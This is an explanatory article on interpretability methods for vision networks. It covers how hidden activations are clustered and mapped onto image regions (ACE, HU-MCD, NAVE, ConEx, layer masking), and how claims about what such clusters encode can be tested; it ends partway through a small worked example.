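# Attributing a neural network's hidden activations to regions of an image, and testing the attributions

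## What does it mean to attribute a hidden representation to part of an image?

A neural network for vision turns a photograph into an answer, such as the name of the object in it, through many layers of calculations. The first layer takes in the pixels, the last puts out a score for each possible answer, and the layers in between hold large arrays of numbers, called the network's activations or hidden representation. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning. They result from training, which adjusts the network's multipliers (weights) until its answers are mostly right. Attributing a hidden representation to part of an image means pairing a group of these numbers with a region of the image. For example, one group might be paired with a bird's head and another with the branch below it.

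Attribution usually produces a map, which is the photograph with a coloured overlay where each colour marks a group of similar activations. Researchers use these maps to see which parts of a scene a network represents differently, and to find networks that respond to a photographer's watermark instead of the animal in the photograph. One map can suggest several claims about the network, and these claims need different evidence.

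### From pixels to a grid of vectors

A colour image 224 pixels on a side, a common size in this research, has three values (red, green and blue) at each of 50,176 positions. A convolutional network slides filters over this grid. At each position it visits, a filter multiplies the values in a small window, often three positions by three, by its weights and adds the results to produce one number. The output of one filter across the whole grid is a channel, which many papers call a unit. The values of all the channels at one position form an activation vector, and the grid of activation vectors for one image is a feature map.

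Deeper layers usually have smaller grids and longer vectors. In ResNet-50, one of the networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), a 224 by 224 pixel image passes through grids with 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 positions on a side. The last grid has 49 positions, each with a vector of 2,048 numbers. If we stretch this grid over the image, each position covers a square 32 pixels wide. In an image of a small bird, that square can include the head, the beak and a lot of sky.

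Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied a different design to images, the transformer, which had become standard for text. Their vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and treats each patch as a language model treats a word. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, in patches $P$ pixels wide, gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. With 224 by 224 pixels and 16-pixel patches, that makes a grid of 14 by 14, or 196. The reduction matters because a transformer compares every item in its input with every other. As *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) points out, the alternative would be a sequence of all 50,176 pixels, and that would mean some 2.5 billion comparisons where the patches need about 38,000.

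Each patch starts as 768 numbers (16 by 16 pixels, three colours). A learned linear map turns these into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. A token has 768 numbers in the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, and 1,280 in the largest. One extra token belongs to no patch, and its final state is the input to the classifier. Every layer updates all the tokens without changing their number or length.

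A convolutional filter covers only a small window, so an activation vector in an early layer can reflect only nearby pixels. In a transformer, a step called self-attention lets each token take in a weighted mixture of all the others, starting in the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also note that the position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout when training begins, so the network has to learn every spatial relation between patches. A token stays associated with its patch's position through the last layer, but the design doesn't require it to retain information about the patch's contents.

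### Segments and clusters

A segmentation model is a separate program that divides the image itself into segments and returns a mask for each, a yes-or-no grid marking which pixels belong to it. Older algorithms such as SLIC group neighbouring pixels of similar colour into small regions called superpixels, without identifying objects. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) presented a trained model, SAM, that outlines whatever lies at a point the user picks. A point on a shirt might mean the shirt or the person wearing it, and in such cases the model offers several nested masks, all unlabelled. Because none of these methods use the network under study, an outline that looks right to a person need not match any division the network makes.

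Clustering algorithms group the network's activation vectors. A vector of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and the algorithm looks for groups of points that lie close together. In k-means, the most common such algorithm, the user chooses a number of clusters $K$, and the algorithm places $K$ centres in the space. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The procedure is unsupervised, meaning it uses no labels, and it returns a cluster number for each vector. Since each vector has a position in the grid, the cluster numbers form a coarse picture that one can lay over the photograph. A person then looks at the result and gives the clusters names such as "head" and "sky".

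The rest of this section uses an example from *Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations* by Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024). They ran 800 pictures of birds through a small convolutional network trained on STL-10, a collection of everyday photographs, and sorted the activations from the network's later blocks into ten clusters. Cluster 1 covered backgrounds, cluster 10 covered patterned feathers, and cluster 8 fell mostly on heads and eyes. Someone who sees cluster 8 mapped onto the pictures could easily conclude that it is the network's bird-head detector.

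### How the task differs from a saliency map

A saliency map is also a coloured overlay, and it is much better known. It shows which pixels affect the network's answer. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out to rank the pixels of an image $I_0$ by their influence on the score $S_c$ for a class $c$. The score is a complicated function of the image, but close to $I_0$ a straight-line approximation will do:

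$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The gradient $w$ has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, and the map shows the largest absolute entry at each pixel. Where the map is bright, a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. The gradient passes back through the hidden layers, but the map doesn't show what those layers represent.

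Grad-CAM, a later method, works on a hidden layer, but it maps support for a class score rather than the hidden representation itself. As the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel of a late feature map and averages it over all positions to give each channel a single weight. It then adds up the weighted channels and keeps only the positive part. With ResNet-50's last grid, this reduces the 2,048 numbers at each position to one. A position over the beak and a position over the wing may hold very different vectors and still get the same value, if both count equally towards "hummingbird". The cluster map preserves that difference but loses the link to the class score. Boubekki and colleagues say their method does not aim to explain the prediction, because it does not involve the classifier.

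Work on tying activations to regions began with labelled pictures. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled images in which people had marked objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, and a computer had named the colour of every pixel. For each channel, they enlarged its grid of values to the size of the image, kept the area where the values were in the channel's top 0.5 per cent, and compared this area with each labelled mask. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4 per cent of the total area the two covered. The method could find only concepts labelled in this collection. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) removed the need for labels by cutting images into segments and grouping them by the network's own activations. From 2023, general-purpose models such as SAM could supply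 segments shaped like objects. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and returns a mask for every matching object in the picture, so investigators can now get named masks for many concepts without annotators.

### Four claims in one sentence

The statement "This cluster in a late layer is the network's bird-head detector" combines four claims. The location claim is that the cluster's activation vectors sit over birds' heads when one lays the grid over the photograph. The source claim is that changing the pixels of the head would change those vectors. The content claim is that the vectors encode "bird head" rather than something that tends to come with bird heads, such as a dark round spot or a sharp outline against the sky. The use claim is that the network's output depends on this encoded property.

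Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the internal workings of networks, make a related distinction between describing a component by what makes it active and describing it by what happens downstream once it is active. They recommend doing both. The first description covers source and content, and the second covers use. They add that any such description is a hypothesis until someone has tested it, and that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

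#### Location without source

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) examined DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels. About 2 per cent of its tokens had a norm (the length of the vector) roughly ten times that of the others. These outliers appeared over patches that closely resembled their neighbours, mostly plain background. The team trained simple linear models to read information from the tokens. The models identified a patch's position correctly 41.7 per cent of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8 per cent of the time from an outlier. They also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from outliers. However, the outliers held more information about the whole image. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs sorted by species, a classifier given one outlier token per image identified the species correctly 84.9 per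 cent of the time, compared with 18.6 per cent when given one ordinary token.

The claim that a cluster of these tokens lies over empty sky would be true as a claim about location. But a patch of sky does not show the species of a bird elsewhere in the frame, so the vectors must have drawn on pixels outside their own patch. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds support by tracing the outliers to a small set of neurons and describing how to move the outliers elsewhere in the image. This would hardly be possible if they were tied to the patches where they normally appear.

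It is less certain how widely the finding applies, since only the three largest of the DINOv2 sizes that Darcet and colleagues compared had outliers. There is also some doubt about what the outliers contain. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) restates the usual reading, in which these tokens lose local detail and gain information about the whole image. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) associates them more often with structure and texture than with recognisable objects. That would change the account of what the outliers are for, but their poor scores on position and pixels would still count against the source claim.

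#### Source without content

Suppose that the vectors in cluster 8 do depend on the pixels beneath them. The cluster covers heads and eyes, but Boubekki and colleagues report that it also covers tails, long feathers and watermarks. They take this mixture as a sign that the network has recognised these parts as high-level concepts related to the bird class. That is hard to accept as it stands, because a watermark isn't part of a bird. The vectors can't all encode "bird head". They might encode "something often found in photographs of birds", or merely fine detail against a smooth background, and the map would look the same in both cases.

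Training data can make this kind of confusion likely. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the players' jerseys were the most important concept for a network's "basketball" class, ahead of the ball. Of the 50 training images they inspected, 48 contained a jersey. If two things nearly always appear together, training does little to make the network separate them, and a person who names the cluster has to guess which one it encodes. The name may be wrong even when only one object is visible. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that image networks often recognise an elephant by the texture of its hide rather than its shape, so a cluster that covers elephants perfectly might encode wrinkled grey skin. They also warn that people can find a plausible theme in the images that most strongly activate an arbitrarily chosen direction in activation space, so a page of convincing bird heads is weaker evidence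 for the name "bird head" than it looks.

#### Content without use

Information can be present in a layer while the output does not depend on it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with channels that respond mainly to one class. They gave each channel a selectivity score,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}},$$

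where $\mu_{max}$ is the channel's average activity for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-max}$ its average for all the other classes. A score of 0 means equal activity for every class, and a score of 1 means activity for one class alone. Then they set channels to zero, one at a time, and measured how much worse the network became. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the loss of a highly selective channel did no more damage than the loss of an unselective one. In networks trained on the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, selective channels mattered somewhat less than the others (a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and damage). The experiment covered selectivity for whole classes only, so it does not directly test a feature such as "head".

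*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) disputed the conclusion. It measured accuracy on specific classes as well as overall accuracy, and found that highly selective units were crucial for specific classes. The two results are compatible. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if these appear equally often in the test, removing a channel that is needed only to recognize hummingbirds would lower overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A claim that the network uses a channel therefore has to specify what it uses the channel for, such as the score for one class or performance across all classes.

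Removing single units also has limits, because other units may carry the same information. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos instead penalised class selectivity during training and measured how well the resulting networks performed. The networks did not need selective units, and in some cases selectivity hurt performance. This is good evidence that a network can do without such units if it has trained without them, but an ordinary network that has developed them may still rely on them.

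## How can image segments be grouped by a network's activations?

The bird-head cluster in the last section came from sorting activation vectors one grid position at a time. Other methods first cut each photograph into segments, use the network to turn each segment into one vector, and then group segments from many photographs by the similarity of their vectors. The result is a set of cut-out pieces, such as forty birds' heads, instead of coloured blocks on a coarse grid. The investigator already knows where each piece lies, so the location claim needs little further support. Whether the vector represents only that piece depends on how the investigator feeds an irregular segment to a network that takes rectangular images.

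### Superpixels sorted by k-means

The method of Ghorbani and colleagues, Automated Concept-based Explanation or ACE, handles one class at a time. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they drew 50 training photographs and ran SLIC on every photograph three times, for 15, 50 and 80 segments. SLIC works much like k-means on pixels. It spaces its starting centres evenly over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearby centre with the smallest distance

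$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + m^2\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ the distance across the image, $S$ the spacing between the starting centres, and $m$ a setting that makes the segments more compact as it rises. With 15 segments, the average piece fills about 7 per cent of the photograph, enough for a small object. With 80 segments it fills 1.25 per cent and may show only a texture. Ghorbani and colleagues wanted textures, parts and whole objects among their candidates. They preferred SLIC to a trained segmentation model because it is fast and can cut at any fineness, and they accepted that some of its segments would be meaningless or would straddle several things.

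One class yields 7,250 segments if SLIC returns as many as requested. ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size and passes it through Inception-V3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. It records the activations at a late layer called mixed_8, which gave the best compromise between earlier layers, which are better at matching colours and textures, and later ones, which are better at matching objects. ACE measures how alike two segments are by the distance between their activations. Ghorbani and colleagues justify this with earlier evidence that distances in the last layers of networks like this one agree well with people's judgements of similarity.

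K-means sorts the segments into 25 clusters. In each cluster ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest the centre, and it then discards whole clusters that seem incidental to the class. One photograph with a large lawn, for example, can supply dozens of nearly identical pieces of grass, which form a tight cluster even if no other photograph contains any. A cluster survives if its segments come from more than half of the photographs. It also survives if they come from more than a quarter and outnumber the photographs, or if there are more than twice as many segments as photographs. (With 50 photographs, these size limits make sense only for clusters counted before the cut to 40.)

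Filtering leaves at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments, or 14 per cent. The wheels on a page match closely partly because the filter removed the poor matches, so their similarity doesn't show that the network's activations fall into neat groups. K-means also returns 25 groups whether or not the data contain 25. Ghorbani and colleagues found separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, but they leave open whether the network represents these differently or whether the three belong together.

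The last step estimates each cluster's importance for the class with an existing method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). A concept activation vector is a direction in activation space that leads from random examples towards examples of a concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly in that direction.

### SAM masks sorted by subspace

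*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) changed both the segmentation and the clustering. Its method, HU-MCD, builds on Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), which clustered single grid positions. HU-MCD uses SAM to segment the images. It takes the finest division where SAM's masks are nested, and keeps every mask that covers at least 1 per cent of the image. The researchers ran HU-MCD on a ResNet-50 with 400 training photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes.

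SAM was trained on masks that people had annotated, so its segments tend to follow the edges of objects and parts. It usually returns a wheel as one segment, where SLIC might return half a wheel and some road. This makes the groups easier to name but limits what they can contain. If the network responds to a texture that covers part of a door and part of a wall, SAM is unlikely to return that area as a segment, and no later step can recover it.

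For the grouping, HU-MCD uses sparse subspace clustering. Instead of going by distance, as k-means does, it groups vectors that lie on the same line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the origin. It first tries to write each vector $x_i$ as a weighted sum of a few of the others:

$$\min_{c_i} \sum_{j \neq i} |c_{ij}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i = \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}\, x_j .$$

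Keeping the sum of the absolute weights small pushes most of them to zero. The vectors with nonzero weights usually come from the same subspace as $x_i$, since vectors from other subspaces would have to cancel each other out. With real data, the algorithm allows a small error in the equation. It then links every pair of vectors with a strength of $|c_{ij}| + |c_{ji}|$ and divides the vectors into a chosen number of groups, so that links are strong within groups and weak between them.

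Among the vectors (10, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 8), the second is 9 units from the first and only about 1.4 from the third, so clustering by distance would group it with the third. Sparse subspace clustering links it to the first instead, because it is exactly one tenth of the first. If a faint and a vivid picture of the same wheel produce the same pattern of activations at different strengths, this method will group them, while k-means may not. A subspace with several dimensions can also represent a concept that varies in several ways, such as a wheel seen from different angles. However, the method assumes that concepts occupy such subspaces, and it will divide any set of vectors into groups even if they don't.

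The user still has to choose the number of groups. Grobrügge and colleagues object that 25, or the 10 used in other work, is arbitrary, and they set the number to the average number of segments per image. This rule adapts to the class, but the number comes from SAM and the photographs rather than from the network's activations. The rule would give the right number if a typical image contained each concept exactly once. But a car seen from the side has two wheels, so the rule counts one concept twice, and a concept that appears in one photograph out of five adds little to the average.

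HU-MCD then describes each cluster by a few directions instead of a centre. It uses principal component analysis to find a small set of perpendicular directions that reproduce the cluster's vectors as closely as possible. These directions span the concept's subspace. A new segment is assigned to the concept in whose subspace its vector is most strongly expressed. One more subspace, perpendicular to all the concept subspaces, covers whatever the concepts miss, which makes it possible to calculate how much of the network's output the concepts account for. ACE has no such subspace, and Grobrügge and colleagues criticise it for discarding segments and clusters without measuring how much information is lost.

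### An activation for an irregular shape

Both methods need a vector for a segment shaped like a tyre or a bird's head, but a convolutional network accepts only a full rectangle of pixels, so the rest of the photograph has to be replaced with something.

#### Cropping and grey fill

ACE isolates each segment and enlarges it. In the paper's main text, the segment is stretched to the input size without preserving its proportions, while the appendix describes padding it with a grey value of 117.5, which Inception-V3 treats as zero. Grobrügge and colleagues describe the procedure as cropping, padding and resizing together, and object that it distorts proportions and discards the segment's size relative to the scene. One of ACE's clusters, for example, contains two car windows, one twice as large as the other. Grouping them helps if the aim is to find windows, but it hides whether the network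 distinguishes near cars from distant ones.

With this treatment, no outside pixel affects the vector, but the added flat grey area and its sharp outline do. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) collected evidence that networks respond to both in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Removing scattered 16-pixel squares from a photograph makes ResNets more likely to classify it as a maze or a crossword. Balasubramanian and Feizi also covered whole objects with masks that followed the objects' outlines. For sunglasses, grey or black fill reduced accuracy much less than their own method did, presumably because a dark patch in the shape of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. Black fill can also suggest the wrong class. When they blacked out a prairie grouse, the network often classified it as a black grouse.

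These tests hid an object and kept its surroundings, whereas ACE keeps the segment and hides everything else, but the outline is the same in both cases. ACE may therefore group round segments on a grey background partly because they are round, even if the network relies on texture to tell the same objects apart in full photographs.

#### Averaging inside the mask

The alternative is to leave the photograph intact. One runs it through the network, lays the mask over the feature map, and averages the activation vectors inside:

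$$\bar{a} = \frac{\sum_p m(p)\, a(p)}{\sum_p m(p)},$$

where $a(p)$ is the vector at position $p$ and $m(p)$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. This adds no grey and no artificial edge, and a single run serves every segment in the image. The vectors are also the ones the network computed for that photograph. With grey fill, the network processes an image that it would never otherwise meet, and its activations for a bird's head on grey need not resemble its activations for the same head on a branch.

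The drawback is that each vector in the last layers of a convolutional network depends on pixels well beyond its own square of the grid. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis considered using the photograph's own activations but decided against it because they would mix in information from outside the segment. The problem is worse for small segments. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a mask at HU-MCD's lower limit of 1 per cent covers about 500 pixels, roughly half of one position in ResNet-50's last grid. There would be hardly any activations to average, and much of their information would come from the surroundings.

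In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) nevertheless average inside the mask for vision transformers. They run the whole image through the network and average the tokens whose patches overlap the segment. Balasubramanian and Feizi describe an earlier approach that drops the hidden patches' tokens, so neither the fill colour nor the outline can affect the result. Elisha and colleagues reject this because the network was trained with all its tokens present, and they say that removing some makes the resulting vectors unstable. However, self-attention has already mixed information from the rest of the image into the tokens they average. They take these tokens from the sixth of twelve layers, where a concept's vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 with new segments showing that concept, compared with 0.40 in the last layer. In a network with outlier tokens like DINOv2's, an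 average over an area of sky could include some of those outliers.

#### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi's method, layer masking, simulates running a convolutional network on an irregularly shaped image. It passes a mask through the network alongside the activations and reapplies it at every layer. Positions at the segment's edge are difficult to handle because the filter's window covers pixels both inside and outside the segment. Discarding these positions shrinks the segment at every layer, so it soon disappears, while keeping them and filling the outside with zeros creates a sudden drop that activates edge-detecting filters.

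They solve this with what they call neighbour padding. Each empty cell next to the segment receives the average of its filled neighbours, and the padding spreads outwards in this way, one ring of cells at a time, until it is as wide as the filter. The values then fade out from the segment without a sharp border. For a layer $g$ with a filter $k$ cells wide, input $x$ and mask $m$, the masked version is

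$$g_{k,m}(x, m) = \big(g_k(\mathrm{Pad}_k(x, m)),\ \mathrm{MaxPool}_k(m)\big).$$

The first part is the ordinary layer applied to the padded input. The second gives the new mask, which is 1 wherever the filter's window touched at least one cell of the segment. The next layer sets everything outside this mask to zero and pads again. An ordinary network averages each channel over the whole grid before the classifier, which would dilute a small segment with zeros. Layer masking therefore divides this average by the proportion of the grid inside the mask.

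No pixels from outside the segment enter the network, and the colour beyond the edge extends the segment's own. To test whether the outline still has an effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi measured how often a ResNet-50 classified images correctly with the object hidden. They then swapped diagonally opposite quarters of the mask, which hides the same area but destroys the outline. If the outline reveals the object's class, accuracy with the intact mask should be higher than the loss of the hidden pixels alone would predict. Of the three treatments they compared, layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the scrambled one, so it revealed the least through the outline.

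They also removed more and more of each photograph in random order and averaged the accuracy over the whole process. With 16-pixel squares, accuracy averaged 0.24 with grey fill and 0.58 with layer masking. With SLIC segments the gap was much smaller (0.42 against 0.54), probably because larger connected holes look less like a crossword. Methods such as ACE and HU-MCD use connected segments, so the smaller gap better indicates what they gain from layer masking. The evidence is still indirect, because the tests measure whether a network can classify what remains of a photograph, while concept discovery needs a good vector for a piece that may fill only a hundredth of it. The gap also depends on training. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with grey areas did about as well under grey fill as under layer masking, or better, although its results for classes such as sunglasses still suggested some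 reliance on the outline.

#### HU-MCD's changes at the edge

In HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues apply layer masking only after the first convolution, which receives the original photograph. They argue that with SAM's close-fitting masks, padding to the 7-pixel width of ResNet-50's first filters would spread the colour of a tyre, for example, outwards until its shape disappeared.

This lets in real pixels from around the segment, which Grobrügge and colleagues call a narrow band of context. If the mask passes through this layer by the rule above, a window counts even when only one of its seven columns touches the segment, so the band can be up to six pixels wide. That is negligible around a large segment, but a square segment at the 1 per cent limit is only about 22 pixels wide, and the band can contain more pixels than the segment does. Small segments such as eyes may therefore be clustered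 partly by their surroundings.

The mask for a background has a hole where the object was, and a band of real pixels around the hole would show the object's outline. When a mask covers more than 25 per cent of the image, HU-MCD shrinks it by the width of the filter, which removes the band. The shape of the hole remains, and layer masking reduces its influence but is not guaranteed to eliminate it. Grobrügge and colleagues call this approach pragmatic but not flawless.

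For convolutional networks, ConEx applies neighbour padding only at the first convolution, to preserve fine boundaries in small parts such as beaks and eyes. Grobrügge and colleagues instead leave the padding out, hoping to gain the same benefit. ConEx's padding keeps real outside pixels away from the segment, but it blurs the area just beyond the edge, where the contrast between a beak and the sky would be.

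### Scoring segments without clusters

SAM segments can also explain a single prediction without any grouping. In 2023, Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Explain Any Concept*, treated the segments of one photograph as players in a cooperative game whose prize is the probability of the predicted class. A segment's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the combinations of other segments it could join:

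$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \binom{n-1}{k-1}^{-1} \sum_{|S| = k-1} \big[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of segments, $S$ is a set of $k-1$ of the others, and $u(S)$ is the probability when only the segments in $S$ are visible. Suppose a photograph has two segments, a dog's head and its body. The probability is 0.6 with only the head visible, 0.4 with only the body, 0.9 with both, and 0 with neither. The head adds 0.6 when it is revealed first and 0.5 when it is revealed after the body, so its value is the average, 0.55. The body's value is 0.35 by the same calculation, and the two values sum to 0.9.

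With 20 segments there are more than a million combinations. Sampling 50,000 of them helps, but running ResNet-50 on that many masked images still took more than 24 hours for one photograph. Sun and colleagues replaced the network with a surrogate that works for that photograph only:

$$f'(b) = f_{fc}(h(b)).$$

The input $b$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which segments are visible. A small trained function $h$ turns it into a vector as long as the one in ResNet-50's last hidden layer, and $f_{fc}$ is the original network's final layer, copied unchanged. $h$ was trained on the original network's outputs for a sample of masked images. An explanation took about four minutes. A plain linear surrogate took about half a minute and did slightly worse on a test of revealing segments in order of importance (78 against 82 out of 100), while a version without the copied layer scored 50.

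Training doesn't require the vector from $h$ to reconstruct the hidden representation. ResNet-50's final layer turns 2,048 numbers into 1,000 class scores, so many different vectors give identical scores, and $h$ can match the network's scores with any of them. Explain Any Concept also doesn't compare photographs, so it can show that one wheel mattered for one car, but not whether the network represents that wheel like other wheels. Its result is closer to a saliency map with well-shaped regions than to the groups that ACE and HU-MCD produce. Like those methods, it depends on the segmentation. In a preliminary study of other kinds of images, Sun and colleagues found that SAM may perform less well, and they warn that badly drawn segments can spoil the explanation.

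### Segments from the network's own features

Kowal and colleagues object to starting from an outside segmentation such as SLIC's, because the network plays no part in it. Their Visual Concept Connectome takes segments from the network's feature maps instead, starting at the highest layer under study. It uses a version of SLIC that operates within a mask to divide that layer's grid into areas within which activations are similar. It then divides each area using the activations of the next layer down, and repeats this until it reaches the lowest layer chosen. At each split, it chooses the number of clusters using a standard measure of how well separated they are, so the number can differ between areas.

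The grouping across photographs then resembles ACE. Each segment goes back through the network at full input size, with zeros outside its boundary. The zeros remove the context, but this black fill brings back the hard outline, and black fill did worse than grey in Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests. The method averages the resulting activations over the grid, k-means sorts them into many clusters, and a later step removes the noisy clusters. The segments' outlines come from the network's own features, which may make the segments a fairer sample of what the network distinguishes, although their activations are still affected by the black surround.

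The main addition is a set of links between layers. TCAV estimates how a concept affects a class score, and Kowal and colleagues extend it to estimate how much a concept in an earlier layer contributes to one in a later layer. This produces a graph of clusters joined by weighted links. For example, they analyse the class "tow truck" in VGG16, an older convolutional network. In the first layers, oriented patterns and the colour brown contribute to a cluster of green and brown stripes. In the middle layers, a cluster of wheels and a cluster of asphalt contribute to a cluster of wheels on the road. In the last convolutional layer, both tow trucks and their surroundings (roads, trees, people, the car being towed) contribute strongly to the network's answer.

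Such a graph is relevant to the content claim. A late cluster that covers birds' heads could depend on earlier clusters for eyes and beaks, or mainly on one for dark spots against a plain background, and it would need a different name in each case. But a person also named the earlier clusters, so a mistake in naming one "asphalt" would carry over to a later cluster named "wheel on the road".

### From clusters to phrases

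ConEx uses text descriptions instead of clustering. A language model, GPT-4o, lists visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" and "friendly expression" for a golden retriever. GroundedSAM, which combines SAM with a detector that finds objects from a description, then searches the photographs for each phrase and masks any matches. SAM 3 does both the detection and the masking in one model and could replace GroundedSAM. Elisha and colleagues keep a concept if GroundedSAM finds it in at least 15 per cent of the class's images and if it passes a 20 per cent threshold for overlap with the object. This left 348 concepts for a collection of bird photographs and 3,602 for ImageNet, although the appendix also gives 4,602 for the latter. The number of concepts depends more on the thresholds than on the network, since stricter thresholds reduced the ImageNet set to 1,022 and looser ones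 raised it to 5,835.

For each concept $k$, they compute vectors for 100 segments that match the phrase and 100 that match other phrases, and subtract one average from the other:

$$\mathrm{CAV}_k = \mu_k^+ - \mu_k^- .$$

To find the concept in a new photograph, ConEx averages this vector over the grid to get one weight per channel. It then takes the weighted sum of the photograph's feature maps and sets negative values to zero. The weights come from isolated segments but the feature maps come from the whole photograph, so a position can score highly because of what lies next to it. Elisha and colleagues produce these maps only for convolutional networks, and they consider the equivalent for transformers an unsolved problem because self-attention mixes information across tokens.

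In ConEx, every concept has a name from the start, so nobody has to guess what a cluster represents. But the network no longer affects which segments are grouped together. If a network failed to distinguish floppy ears from the fur around them, ACE or HU-MCD might put the two in one cluster, and a careful reader could notice. ConEx would still produce a vector for "floppy ears", because one can subtract the averages of any two sets of segments.

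Elisha and colleagues therefore check each vector against segments they had set aside. On ResNet-50, the average cosine similarity between a concept's vector and new segments of that concept was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for vectors made by ACE's method. The check covers only segments that show the concept, so a vector for "floppy ears" that resembled every piece of a dog equally well could also score highly. Showing that the network separates ears from fur would also require measuring the vector's average similarity to segments of fur.

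## How can activations be clustered first and then laid over the image?

ACE, HU-MCD and ConEx take their outlines from SLIC or SAM, which run without the network under study. Other methods cluster the activation vectors first, then colour each position of the grid by its cluster. The regions therefore come from the network's own activations and don't have to follow the edges of objects. But the outlines are only as fine as the grid, and the user has to choose which layers to include and how much weight to give each.

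### NAVE step by step

Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations (NAVE) produced the bird-head cluster. The user chooses a set of layers, a number of clusters $K$ and an output grid. Boubekki and colleagues recommend giving the grid the resolution of the earliest chosen layer. NAVE runs each image through the network and takes the feature map of every chosen layer. Because the maps differ in size, it enlarges each one to the output grid by interpolation, filling the new positions with mixtures of the nearest vectors.

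Interpolation makes a map smoother without adding information about where things are. STL-10's images are 96×96 pixels. If ResNet-18, the network in the bird example, receives them at that size, its last three blocks have 12×12, 6×6 and 3×3 grids. NAVE would stretch the 9 vectors of the last grid over 144 positions. When Boubekki and colleagues added small black boxes to chest X-rays as watermarks, the clusters that captured a box were much larger than the box. The coarseness of late grids may explain this result.

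Next, NAVE divides each vector by its length, so that all vectors have length 1, and then by one more than the layer's number of channels. It joins the results from all $L$ layers at a position $p$ into one long vector:

$$v(p) = \left[\frac{u_1(p)}{(1+c_1)\,\lVert u_1(p)\rVert},\; \dots,\; \frac{u_L(p)}{(1+c_L)\,\lVert u_L(p)\rVert}\right].$$

Here $u_j(p)$ is the vector from the enlarged map of layer $j$, and $c_j$ is that layer's number of channels. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, used an earlier version of the method, with the same steps, to cut single images into superpixels. They wanted a balance between layers because if the first layers count too much, the regions follow the edges in the picture and the information in the deeper layers is lost.

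After the division by length, every layer could contribute equally to the distance between two positions, but the division by channel count then gives less weight to the deeper layers, which have more channels. In ResNet-18, blocks 2, 3 and 4 have 128, 256 and 512 channels. If two positions differ equally in all three blocks after the division by length, block 2 supplies about 76 per cent of the squared distance between them and block 4 about 5 per cent. When Boubekki and colleagues left out the divisions in the earlier paper, they judged by eye that the regions became less meaningful for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 but stayed good for VGG16.

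Finally, k-means looks for the $K$ centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ that minimise the total squared distance between each vector and its nearest centre:

$$\min_{\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K} \sum_p \min_k \lVert v(p) - \mu_k \rVert^2 .$$

NAVE colours each position by the number of its nearest cluster centre. If the coloured map has to be enlarged again, each new pixel copies the number of the closest position, because averaging the numbers 1 and 3 would give 2, which is a different cluster.

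### A feature map with four positions

A single layer with two channels and a 2 by 2 grid is small enough to cluster by hand. With only one layer, dividing by the channel count shrinks every value equally, so it can be left out.

| Position | Activation vector | Length | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (6, 8) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Top right | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 1) |
| Bottom left | (8, 6) | 10 | (0.8, 0.6) |
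| Bottom right | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) |

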